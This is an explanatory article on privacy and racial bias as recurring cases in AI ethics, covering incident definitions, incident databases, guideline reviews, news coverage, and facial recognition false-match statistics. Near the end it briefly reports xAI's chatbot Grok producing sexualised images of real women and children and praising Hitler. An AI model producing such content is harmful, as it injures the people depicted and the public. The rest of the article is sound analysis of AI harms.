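# Privacy and Racial Bias as Recurring Failure Cases in AI Ethics

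## AI incidents, AI principles and the terms used to describe them

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on examples, and a few recur often: facial recognition software that mistakes one person for another, companies that gather or use personal data improperly, and systems that work worse for some racial groups than for others. Writers usually classify racial differences in performance under the principle of fairness and misused data under privacy, and facial recognition appears under both.

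A composite of real cases shows why classifying incidents by principle is awkward. Police officers run a blurred still from a shop camera through software that compares the face with millions of stored photographs. It returns the name of a man who was nowhere near the shop, and they arrest him. The company that sold the search had copied his photograph from a social network without asking him, and its software makes this sort of mistake more often with faces of his race than with others.

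A civil rights lawyer would call the arrest a failure of fairness because of the unequal error rate. A privacy regulator would start with the copied photograph, which would be a problem even if the search had identified the right man. An engineer may see a safety failure, since the software was used in a setting where wrong answers put people in cells, and it gave one. His family might raise the question of accountability by asking why no officer checked where he had been that day, and who answers for that. All four descriptions are consistent with the facts, and the label the case gets depends on who chooses it and for what purpose.

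### Incidents and hazards

Before anyone can count such events they need a word for them, and a rule for what the word covers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published one in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four sorts of harm qualify:

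- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The wrongful arrest is an incident. If testers had found the unequal error rate before any police force bought the software, it would have been a hazard. Near misses are also hazards, such as an arrest that officers called off at the last minute because someone noticed that the suspect was too short to be the person they were looking for.

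This definition does not mention privacy or race by name. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes an earlier OECD wording that covered infringements of human rights "including privacy and non-discrimination". The 2024 text still refers to human rights but drops these examples. Both kinds of failure now fall under the same heading as hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation, so anyone who wants to count them separately has to define their own categories.

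The word "development" also matters. Perset and Aranda point out that building a system can do harm before it is widely used, for example by training a model on proprietary information. By the same reasoning, copying the man's photograph could be an incident even without a search or an arrest.

### The three main databases

Few organisations have to report AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, and California and New York have narrower rules for a few frontier developers. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports as of May 2026. The public record therefore consists mostly of journalists' reports, which three incident databases collect.

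Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, launched the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an old one or falls outside the scope. Their rules differ from the OECD's. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors record alleged harms as incidents without ruling on whether the allegations are true. They also count near harms, which the OECD would call hazards, as incidents. They exclude harms that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and gathering data to train a system does not pass this test by itself. The copied photograph might therefore never get its own entry, although the OECD's wording could cover it.

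Very few people submit reports to the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues found 5,866 submissions from 123 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones. The database's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents. Those incidents would be about three-fifths of the 1,460 that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Agarwal and Nene found that his share was 23% in May 2024. What the database contains now depends heavily on what one editor reads and chooses to log.

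The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It has since become a public resource, independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It too takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It has the broadest scope of the three because it also admits controversies. Agarwal and Nene found 905 entries there in May 2024, compared with 657 in the AI Incident Database. They noted that some of the AIAAIC entries, such as one on Adobe's training of an image generator on a competitor's pictures, might not qualify as incidents under a stricter definition.

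The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify cases in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories that mention AI. A small language model discards clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD is still developing a way for outsiders to submit cases.

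Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor, more than six times as many incidents as in the AI Incident Database. The monitor can count the same event more than once, so these totals don't show that the smaller database misses five events in six. The monitor groups articles about an event for four days, after which a new article is likely to become a new entry. A wrongful arrest, for example, may return to the news years later because of a lawsuit. Editors at the AI Incident Database would attach the lawsuit to the original incident.

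Both approaches still depend on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters: somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI had a part in it, record it and tell someone, and then the database has to pick up the story. Sudden, dramatic harm to an identifiable English speaker passes easily, while cases of algorithmic bias that reach a court have a moderate chance. The least likely to pass is a hypothetical credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. This suggests that the databases are a better guide to arrests than to loan refusals, which matters when estimating how often each kind of failure occurs.

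### AI principles and where the lists came from

An AI principle is a general value, such as fairness or privacy, that AI systems should respect under a given guideline. Companies, governments and campaign groups published many such guidelines in the late 2010s, and researchers soon began to count the principles in them.

In the review that later writers cite most readily, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 AI ethics documents, 88% of them released after 2016, and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third of the documents, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

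The fairness category was broader than the privacy category, which may explain part of fairness's considerable lead in these figures. A document counted towards justice and fairness if it mentioned bias, discrimination, inclusion, equality, diversity, redress or access to the benefits of AI. It counted towards privacy only if it mentioned privacy itself or personal or private information. The categories also overlapped. Jobin and colleagues found that when guidelines specified the harms that non-maleficence forbids, they mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, so both failures could also be classified under that third principle.

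*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) focuses more on who disagreed than on agreement. It covers 112 documents published between January 2016 and July 2019: 54 from public bodies, 26 from private companies and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), a group that here includes universities. Two researchers scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. The five highest-scoring topics were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability, much the same as in the earlier review.

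The sectors differed in other ways.

| | Public bodies | Private companies | NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Average score per topic, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 14 | 46 |

Public bodies gave far more attention to unemployment and economic growth than companies did. NGOs emphasized accountability, misuse and misinformation. Companies gave relatively high priority to bias and transparency. Schiff and colleagues suggest this is because a firm can claim to fix these problems with better engineering, without asking whether it should be in that line of business. They say the same of privacy and explainability in a later summary. This explanation is plausible, though the scores alone cannot establish a motive. Document length also matters, since a 14-page statement has less room for 25 topics.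 When the researchers left out the topics that a document never mentioned, the depth of discussion was similar in all three sectors.

The sectors differed more in how they produced their documents. About three-quarters of the public-sector documents came out of some form of wider consultation, but only about a quarter of the company documents did. More than half of the public-sector documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with one in three NGO documents and one in five company documents.

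Both reviews are dated because the documents they cover were written before ChatGPT. Misinformation and psychological effects were among the topics that received the least attention in the 112 documents, but both are now regularly in the news because of deepfakes and chatbots.

Later reviews have changed the order of the list more than its contents. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, an analysis of 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022, found transparency in 82.5%, reliability in 78% and fairness in 75.5%, with privacy outside the top three. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025) ranks privacy and transparency joint first, with fairness just behind. These rankings are hard to compare because each team drew up its own categories. They are also not fully independent. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), for example, draws its list of common principles from earlier reviews,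 including the one by Jobin and colleagues.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy as four AI principles that have made it into legislation. The OECD's AI principles, as revised in 2024, put fairness and privacy in the same clause, alongside the rule of law and human rights.

### Bias, discrimination and fairness

Guidelines tend to conflate these three words, but each concerns a different question. In many arguments about racial bias in AI, the people disagreeing are answering different questions.

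Bias here means a statistical difference between groups. If a face search wrongly matches one in 10,000 innocent people from one racial group and five in 10,000 from another, it is racially biased. Anyone with the test results can confirm this without judging whether the difference is morally wrong.

Discrimination is a legal wrong. A court will consider whether the law covers the kind of decision at issue, whether race is a protected ground, who was disadvantaged and whether the organisation had a sufficient justification. In many countries, a rule that looks neutral can still be unlawful if it disadvantages one race more than others without good reason. A difference in a system's error rates between races is evidence in such a case, but it doesn't prove discrimination by itself. If no one uses the system on a real person, there may be no one to bring a claim.

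Fairness is the value behind both the privacy and the racial bias cases, and the hardest to define. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Aristotle's rule that like cases should be treated alike, and observes that everyone accepts the rule but that it settles nothing, because people disagree about which similarities matter. A screening programme for sickle cell disease will flag more Black patients than white ones, because the disease is more common among people of African descent. Few would call the programme unfair, even though its outcomes differ by race. A lender whose model turns down more Black applicants may likewise argue that the model only follows real differences in risk, but that defence is disputed. Statistics cannot settle the dispute, because the parties disagree about what would count as a justification.

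Organizations can also choose terms that suit their interests. Jobin and colleagues noticed that private companies wrote about fairness and unwanted bias considerably more often than about discrimination, the only one of the three that can make a company legally liable.

### Privacy, data protection and data governance

Privacy also has closely related terms. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines often left privacy undefined and explained it in terms of data protection or data security, as if it required only legal compliance and secure systems.

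Privacy, as a value, requires that others gather, use and share information about people only in ways those people could accept. The man in the composite case put his photograph online for his friends. He has reason to complain about the company that copied it for a police search tool, regardless of the law in his country.

Data protection law sets out when an organisation may process personal data, what it must tell people and what they can demand in return. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Data protection and privacy overlap largely but not completely. A firm can break data protection law by failing to keep the required records, without affecting anyone's private life. It can also do something most people would find intrusive where no statute forbids it.

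Data governance is how an organisation handles its data from day to day, including who may open a file, how long the file is kept and whether anyone records where it came from. Without it, the other two often have little practical effect. If the company kept no record of where it found its photographs, it may be unable to find and delete the man's picture when he asks, even if the law entitles him to deletion and the company is willing.

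## How often facial recognition, privacy and racial bias appear in the record

People cite these cases often, and researchers sometimes write as if they were also the most common failures of AI. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 cases from the AIAAIC Repository, justifies its focus on privacy and ethical incidents partly by calling them "frequently reported". But the study covers only those incidents and doesn't separate the privacy cases from the rest, so it can't show how common either kind is compared with, say, car crashes.

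Broader counts are mixed. Racial discrimination was one of the most common problems in the AI Incident Database up to 2021. Privacy ranked low there, though it ranks higher in the OECD's monitor. Since 2023, deepfakes and fraud have been much more common than either in the AI Incident Database.

The categories also overlap. A single wrongful arrest can involve facial recognition, privacy and racial bias, so adding their shares together would count some cases more than once.

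### The AI Incident Database up to 2021

Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, sorted 150 entries from the AI Incident Database by the kind of ethical problem involved. The incidents date from 2010 to 2021. They drew eight categories from the incidents themselves rather than from an existing list of principles, and an incident could belong to more than one.

| Issue | Incidents | Share of the 186 labels | Share of the 150 incidents |
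|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate use (bad performance) | 48 | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Racial discrimination | 38 | 20.4% | 25.3% |
| Physical safety | 32 | 17.2% | 21.3% |
| Unfair algorithm (evaluation) | 22 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Gender discrimination | 19 | 10.2% | 12.7% |
| Privacy | 12 | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Unethical (illegal) use | 11 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Mental health | 4 | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The paper prints only the smaller set of percentages, which a reader could easily misunderstand. It gives racial discrimination as 20.4%, which is 38 divided by 186, the total number of labels across the eight categories. That total is higher than the 150 incidents because some incidents have two or more labels. The 20.4% is correct as a share of labels, but race was an issue in 38 of the 150 incidents, or 25.3%.

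Racial discrimination came second to "inappropriate use", which is barely an ethical category. It covers AI that didn't work as well as people had hoped, such as the factory robots that Elon Musk admitted had slowed Tesla's production. Without that category, racial discrimination would be the most common problem in the sample. Fairness as a whole would have an even larger lead. Racial discrimination, gender discrimination and unfair evaluation, which most guidelines would count as fairness problems, together make up 79 of the 186 labels, or 42%.

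Privacy ranks sixth partly because of how Wei and Zhou defined it. They describe privacy issues as mostly organisations using people's information for profit or for their own ends, and their example is software that monitored students during remote exams. They also sorted the incidents by application, and 14 involved companies, including Starbucks and Amazon, that used AI to supervise their employees. The whole sample has only 12 privacy labels, so at least two of those 14 incidents did not receive one. Counting all workplace monitoring as a privacy issue would have produced a higher total.

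Facial recognition is a technology, so it is listed among the applications rather than the eight issues. It appears there as "identity authentication", with 14 incidents, behind service robots (31), language and vision models (27) and self-driving cars (17). In one incident, a passport system in New Zealand rejected an Asian man's photograph because it classified his eyes as closed. But not all 14 were about race. People also unlocked iPhones with artificial faces or a twin's face, which is a security problem regardless of the owner's race.

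Wei and Zhou each labelled the incidents independently and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. They scored 1 for both racial discrimination and privacy, and averaged 0.94 over all categories. The only really low score was 0.44 for recruitment, because one of them put dismissals decided by AI under recruitment and the other put them under supervision. Perfect agreement shows that they applied the same rule in the same way, but others might not choose that rule, and Wei and Zhou met regularly to refine the categories. They also picked incidents with detailed information instead of drawing them at random, which probably favoured cases that journalists had covered at length.

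Wei and Zhou then compared the eight issues with the three principles that Jobin and colleagues had found most often in AI guidelines, and concluded that the two sets were consistent. The racial and gender cases fit justice and fairness, and the physical injuries fit non-maleficence. However, none of the eight issues corresponds to transparency, the most common principle. They argue instead that a lack of transparency underlies many of the failures.

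The comparison left out privacy because it was only the fifth most common principle. Including it would have made the match between guidelines and incidents look worse, since privacy appeared in more than half of the guidelines but in only 8% of the incidents. Some gap is to be expected because a guideline usually lists several principles while most incidents have only one label, but the gap for fairness is much smaller.

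### Larger counts

Privacy has almost the same share in a larger, more recent count of the same database. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a language model to sort incidents into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. The AI Incident Database shows the results for 988 incidents, including 283 for malicious use, 261 for system failures, 219 for discrimination and toxicity, 109 for misinformation, and 76 (7.7%) for privacy and security.

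"Discrimination and toxicity" is a much broader heading than racial bias and includes chatbots that produce hate speech or dangerous advice, so its 22% share overstates how often racial bias appears. A narrower subcategory, "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", has 115 incidents (12%), but these include discrimination by gender and other traits as well as race. A face search that makes more mistakes with Black people might instead fall under "unequal performance across groups". That subcategory has at most 84 incidents, since it isn't among the five largest and the fifth has 84.

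The catalogue's privacy heading includes some cases that have little to do with personal information, such as attacks on AI systems. It also leaves out some privacy cases, because the catalogue puts malicious surveillance in the same domain as scams.

The order is different in the OECD's monitor, where privacy ranks ahead of discrimination. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) analyses 3,494 records from the monitor, dated from January 2014 to October 2024. The largest of the six categories is system safety and reliability, with 1,017 records, followed by physical and psychological harm with 721, privacy and data protection with 534 (15.3%), and discrimination and bias with 456 (13.1%). Privacy has about twice the share it has in the AI Incident Database.

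The OECD and the AI Incident Database use different categories, and the OECD's definition can include disputes over data collection that the database's editors would reject. Privacy cases are therefore not necessarily twice as common in the material the OECD's software searches.

The study's researchers mainly looked for themes. They used four methods to group records with similar vocabulary, and six groups appeared under all four: self-driving cars, facial recognition, deepfakes, ChatGPT and other generative AI, social media platforms, and algorithmic bias. Two of the standard examples, facial recognition and algorithmic bias, are thus stable themes in a large sample that nobody assembled to illustrate them.

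Their size is less stable across methods. Facial recognition makes up between 10% and 14% of the records. It is the largest specialised theme under one method, with 362 records, but under another it has 363 and deepfakes have 502. The counts for algorithmic bias vary too widely for any single figure to mean much. One method gave 255 records, and another gave 1,035 because its group for algorithmic bias also included general AI stories that fitted nowhere else.

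Different methods also agreed less often about which records belonged under facial recognition, matching on 66% to 68% of them, compared with 84% to 89% for self-driving cars. This may be because stories about Tesla crashes use a small set of words that few other stories share, while the words typical of the facial recognition group include "police" and "cameras" but also "privacy", "law", "China" and "Clearview", a company that sells face searches to police forces. The group seems to mix mistaken identity with state surveillance and arguments over regulation. Even if a tenth of the records are about facial recognition, far fewer may be about a false match.

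The United States accounts for 48% of the records, China for 12% and the United Kingdom for 9%. The study attributes this partly to the monitor's reliance on English-language sources. Any share calculated from this sample therefore largely reflects American records, and is weak evidence of how often AI systems mistreat ethnic minorities in, for example, Brazil or Indonesia.

### Changes since 2022

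The same study divides its records at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The distinctive words in the earlier records include almost every word someone would use to describe the standard cases, such as "facial", "recognition", "police", "surveillance", "bias" and "discrimination", as well as terms for self-driving cars. The distinctive words in the later records include "chatgpt", "generative", "hallucination", "jailbreak" and "misinformation".

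The study's figures for the growth in reporting are less reliable than its evidence of a change in vocabulary, which is so marked that a few misdated records could hardly have produced it. The study reports a 4.6-fold rise after ChatGPT, but its own monthly averages, 12.0 before and 95.9 after, make the rise eightfold. The yearly totals don't fit either, because 892 records for 2023 and 198 for the first ten months of 2024 would leave more than 1,100 of the 2,206 post-ChatGPT records for December 2022 alone.

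The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Until 2022, the database had recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

When a total grows this fast, a category can lose share without getting any smaller. If the AI Incident Database had recorded 40 cases of racial bias in both 2024 and 2025, their share would have dropped from 17% to 11%, with just as many people harmed. With 50 cases in 2025, the share would still have dropped, even though the number of cases had grown by a quarter.

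The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including privacy, synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and health. It distinguishes themes whose share of coverage is increasing from those whose share is declining or intermittent. The yearly number of reports on a theme may rise even while its share declines.

Reports of discrimination seem to have fallen in number as well as in share. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for *TIME*, used the MIT classification to track each type of incident over time. Reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation both fell in 2025, even though the total rose steeply. Reports of malicious AI use, mostly for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022.

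Booth also wrote that before 2023, facial recognition was among the technologies that appeared most often in incident reports, along with self-driving cars and social media moderation software. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. That comparison excludes the sexualised images of real women and children that users produced with xAI's chatbot Grok from late December 2025, which by one estimate came to 6,700 an hour.

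The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which charts the same classification, shows that since 2020 toxic content has made up a growing share of the discrimination and toxicity domain, and unfair discrimination a shrinking share. The domain could therefore hold steady while the cases most people have in mind, such as a biased hiring tool or loan model, made up less of it. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, for instance, would fall in the same domain because it fits the definition of toxic content.

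According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, fraud's share of incidents, by contrast, rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the fall in discrimination reports. First, Booth's total for 2025 covers only the first ten months, and if the classified incidents stop at the same point, some of the fall may come from the two missing months. Second, software classifies the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that this software agrees with a panel of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it still advises treating trends as indicative. Third, a change in what Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, chooses to log could look like a change in how often incidents happen. These factors could explain a modest fall in a category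 with a few dozen cases a year, but not an eightfold rise in malicious use.

Part of the shift also comes from how the MIT catalogue classifies new kinds of case. Making a sexual deepfake of a classmate is close to a textbook violation of privacy, because it uses her photographs in a way she would never accept. But the catalogue includes sexual imagery under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, in the domain of malicious use. Privacy may therefore be a bigger part of the recent record than the cases under its own heading suggest.

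Incident counts also give every entry equal weight. A wrongful arrest is one entry, and a company copying millions of people's photographs is at most one. Atherton told Booth that the rising total partly reflects closer media attention. Mylius said that some harms are sudden crises, while privacy problems and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but become serious as they add up over time. A low count for privacy could therefore mean either that such harm is rare or that it seldom makes the news.

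### News coverage

Incident databases record particular events from the news. Journalists also write about AI risks in general, and the standard cases make up a smaller part of that coverage. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to select the articles that described a negative effect of AI, which left 12,385. GPT-4o then assigned each effect to one of the same seven MIT domains, so an article could count towards several.

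| Country | Articles describing a negative effect | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 14.4% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 15.4% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
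| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.8% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 15.0% |
| All six | 12,385 | 36.1% | 33.1% | 20.1% | 14.9% |

Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as job losses, inequality and energy use, received the most coverage overall. That result depends heavily on the United States, which supplied almost two-thirds of the articles. Malicious use came first in four of the six countries. Discrimination and toxicity came third overall, narrowly ahead of system failures and misinformation. Privacy and security came sixth of seven.

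Socioeconomic harm is the most common subject in news about AI, yet the MIT AI Risk Repository counts no more than three incidents of it in any year. A newspaper can run a long article on what AI may do to employment without describing an event that a database editor could log. Discrimination and privacy therefore look more prominent among the harms of AI in incident databases than in the press.

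Privacy's share of coverage varied little between countries, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Discrimination's share varied more, from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the conflicts in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid could explain the high figures for Israel and South Africa. This is plausible, but the samples are small, with 69 articles in Israel and 50 in South Africa.

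Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets on the right devoted 36.1% of their articles to discrimination and toxicity, compared with 24.9% for outlets on the left. But an earlier study of British coverage, which they cite, found that it was left-leaning outlets that emphasised discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy.

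The two sides were writing about different things, which explains most of the puzzle. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of colour and on the arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. GPT-4o put both kinds of story in the same domain. A large share for discrimination in the news therefore doesn't mean that many stories are about the kind of racial bias AI ethics usually discusses. The right-leaning sample was also small, at fewer than 500 articles.

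The team's search method also affected which articles reached the sample. Their 40 search terms included "facial recognition" and "predictive policing", but none specific to privacy or data protection. A story on the sale of personal data would be included only if it also used a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The team couldn't retrieve most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so the results lean towards free outlets.

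Such rankings depend on the categories used. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study by the same three researchers, covers news from 27 countries over the same period but uses the researchers' own six broad categories. Societal risks ranked first and legal and rights-related risks second. Neither discrimination nor privacy has its own category, so these results can't confirm or contradict where the two ranked in the other study.

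### Research papers and business opinion

Fairness is a more common topic in academic work. Stanford HAI used keywords to find papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences and sort them into four topics. Of the 1,521 papers accepted in 2025, 641 dealt with security and safety, 462 (about 30%) with fairness and bias, 405 with transparency and explainability, and 248 (about 16%) with privacy and data governance. Some papers count under more than one topic.

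The number of fairness papers rose from 408 in 2024 to 462 in 2025, but their share of the total fell from 32% to 30% because the other topics grew faster. Privacy papers grew by 33%, the highest rate of the four topics, but from the lowest base. Stanford HAI calls security and safety the fastest-growing topic, which is true only of the number of papers added.

The choice of conferences probably makes fairness look more common. One of the six is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where two-thirds of the papers count as responsible AI, compared with about 8% at the four large general conferences. The count doesn't separate race from other traits, so a paper on gender bias in translation counts the same as one on skin colour in face recognition. It also covers only computer science venues and closely related conferences, while philosophers and lawyers who write about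 AI mostly publish elsewhere.

Companies rank the two concerns in the opposite order. In 2025 Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, but not in China, which AI risks they considered relevant. Inaccuracy came first with 74%, followed by cybersecurity with 72% and regulatory compliance with 63%. Privacy came fourth of 15 risks with 54%, down from 60% in 2024. Equity and fairness came ninth with 30%, down from 34%.

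The gap was similar for action, with 44% of respondents working to reduce privacy risks and 22% working to reduce risks to equity and fairness. The share working on equity and fairness had fallen from 29% a year earlier.

Companies may judge which risks are relevant by what could cost them money or bring in a regulator. Someone who has been denied a loan or wrongly arrested might rank the risks quite differently. The survey is therefore weak evidence about public opinion, including whether people worry more about racial bias and privacy than about fraud, deepfakes or losing their jobs.

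## How facial recognition misidentifies people and leads to wrongful arrests

In a British test published in 2025, police software picked the right person out of about 180,000 photographs in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The right person was among the photographs in every search. Software this accurate can still lead police to the wrong person, because when they have no photograph of the culprit, the best match is always somebody else.

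### How a search works

Facial recognition has two main uses. Verification checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone or walks through a passport gate. Identification searches for a face among many stored ones, usually to find out who someone is. To identify a suspect, an officer submits a picture, called the probe image, and the software compares it with a gallery of named photographs. This takes five steps.

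1. The software finds the face in the picture, locates the eyes, and rotates and scales the face to a standard position. If it can't find the eyes, an operator can mark them by hand.
2. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred, which engineers call a template. They train the network on photographs of many people until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people don't. The individual numbers rarely stand for anything as simple as the width of a nose.
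3. The software compares this template with the stored template for each photograph in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It discards every pair that scores below a threshold, which the police can set.
5. It returns the remaining photographs as a list of candidates, highest score first, for a person to look through.

Developers use different scales for similarity scores, so a threshold of 0.8 may be strict in one product and loose in another. A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of a correct match. If the police set no threshold, the software returns a full list of candidates for any face, even if the person isn't in the gallery.

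### False matches and false non-matches

A false match occurs when a facial recognition system matches images of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person. In verification, such as unlocking a phone, a false match lets a stranger in and a false non-match locks the owner out. Raising the similarity threshold for a match makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common.

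An identification search compares one face with every face in a stored gallery, so testers usually count errors per search rather than per comparison. In searches for people who are in the gallery, the true positive rate is the share of searches that return the right person, and the rest are misses. In searches for people who are not in the gallery, the false positive rate is the share that return someone anyway.

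The two rates are easy to confuse, and officials tend to quote the more flattering one. The *Summary* (2025) of the British test by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports that the software returns a match in over 99% of searches when the true match is in the gallery. This true positive rate doesn't measure what happens when the culprit is not in the gallery, which is when a wrongful arrest is most likely to begin. The person at risk is then a stranger whose photograph the software returns.

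### Why large galleries produce false matches

Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons, and that the police search for a man who isn't among the 1 million people in their gallery. If f is the false match rate per comparison and N is the number of stored faces, the probability that all N comparisons avoid a false match is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^N, or about 9.5% in this case. If the false match rate is ten times higher for the man's racial group, the chance is about 63%.

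| Stored faces | Chance of a false match, f = 1 in 10 million | Chance of a false match, f = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 19 million | 85.0% | more than 99.9% |

The gallery in the last row is about the size of the British police's national gallery. At that size, almost every search for someone who isn't in the gallery produces at least one false match at either rate, so the chance of a false match differs little between groups. The number of people falsely matched still differs, averaging 1.9 per search at the lower rate and 19 at the higher one.

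The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the same false match rate applies to the whole gallery. But some faces resemble many others, so false matches tend to cluster in certain searches. The rate also varies within the gallery, because people are most likely to be confused with others of their own sex, age and ethnic origin. If only a tenth of the million stored faces belong to the man's group, and the higher rate applies only to them, the chance of a false match is about 17% instead of 63%. A tenfold gap in a laboratory can therefore be much smaller in a real search, depending on whose photographs the police hold.

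### Gender Shades and the American tests

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of racial bias in face analysis, tested whether commercial software could classify faces as male or female, not whether it could identify people. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The worst-performing product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

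The 34.7% is an error rate for software that guesses a person's sex, though people sometimes cite it as the rate at which facial recognition mistakes one Black woman for another. Software that guesses sex doesn't compare a face with a stored one, so it can't produce a false match. The study showed that companies were selling face analysis products without finding, or without fixing, large differences in accuracy between groups. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits the study with prompting the US government's tests of demographic differences, which produced better evidence.

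In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that tests facial recognition algorithms, published its first large study of how their accuracy varies by demographic group. The study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used more than 18 million photographs from government files. Most of the algorithms performed differently across groups. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

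NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a table of results last updated in March 2025, covers newer algorithms. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. It then measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using high-quality frontal portraits. These pairs are harder to tell apart than random pairs because people who share all three traits tend to look more alike.

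False positive rates can still differ greatly between demographic groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, cites an analysis of the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. In another NIST result, which the identity-checking company Verihubs quotes, a threshold that produced one false match in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 produced about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over.

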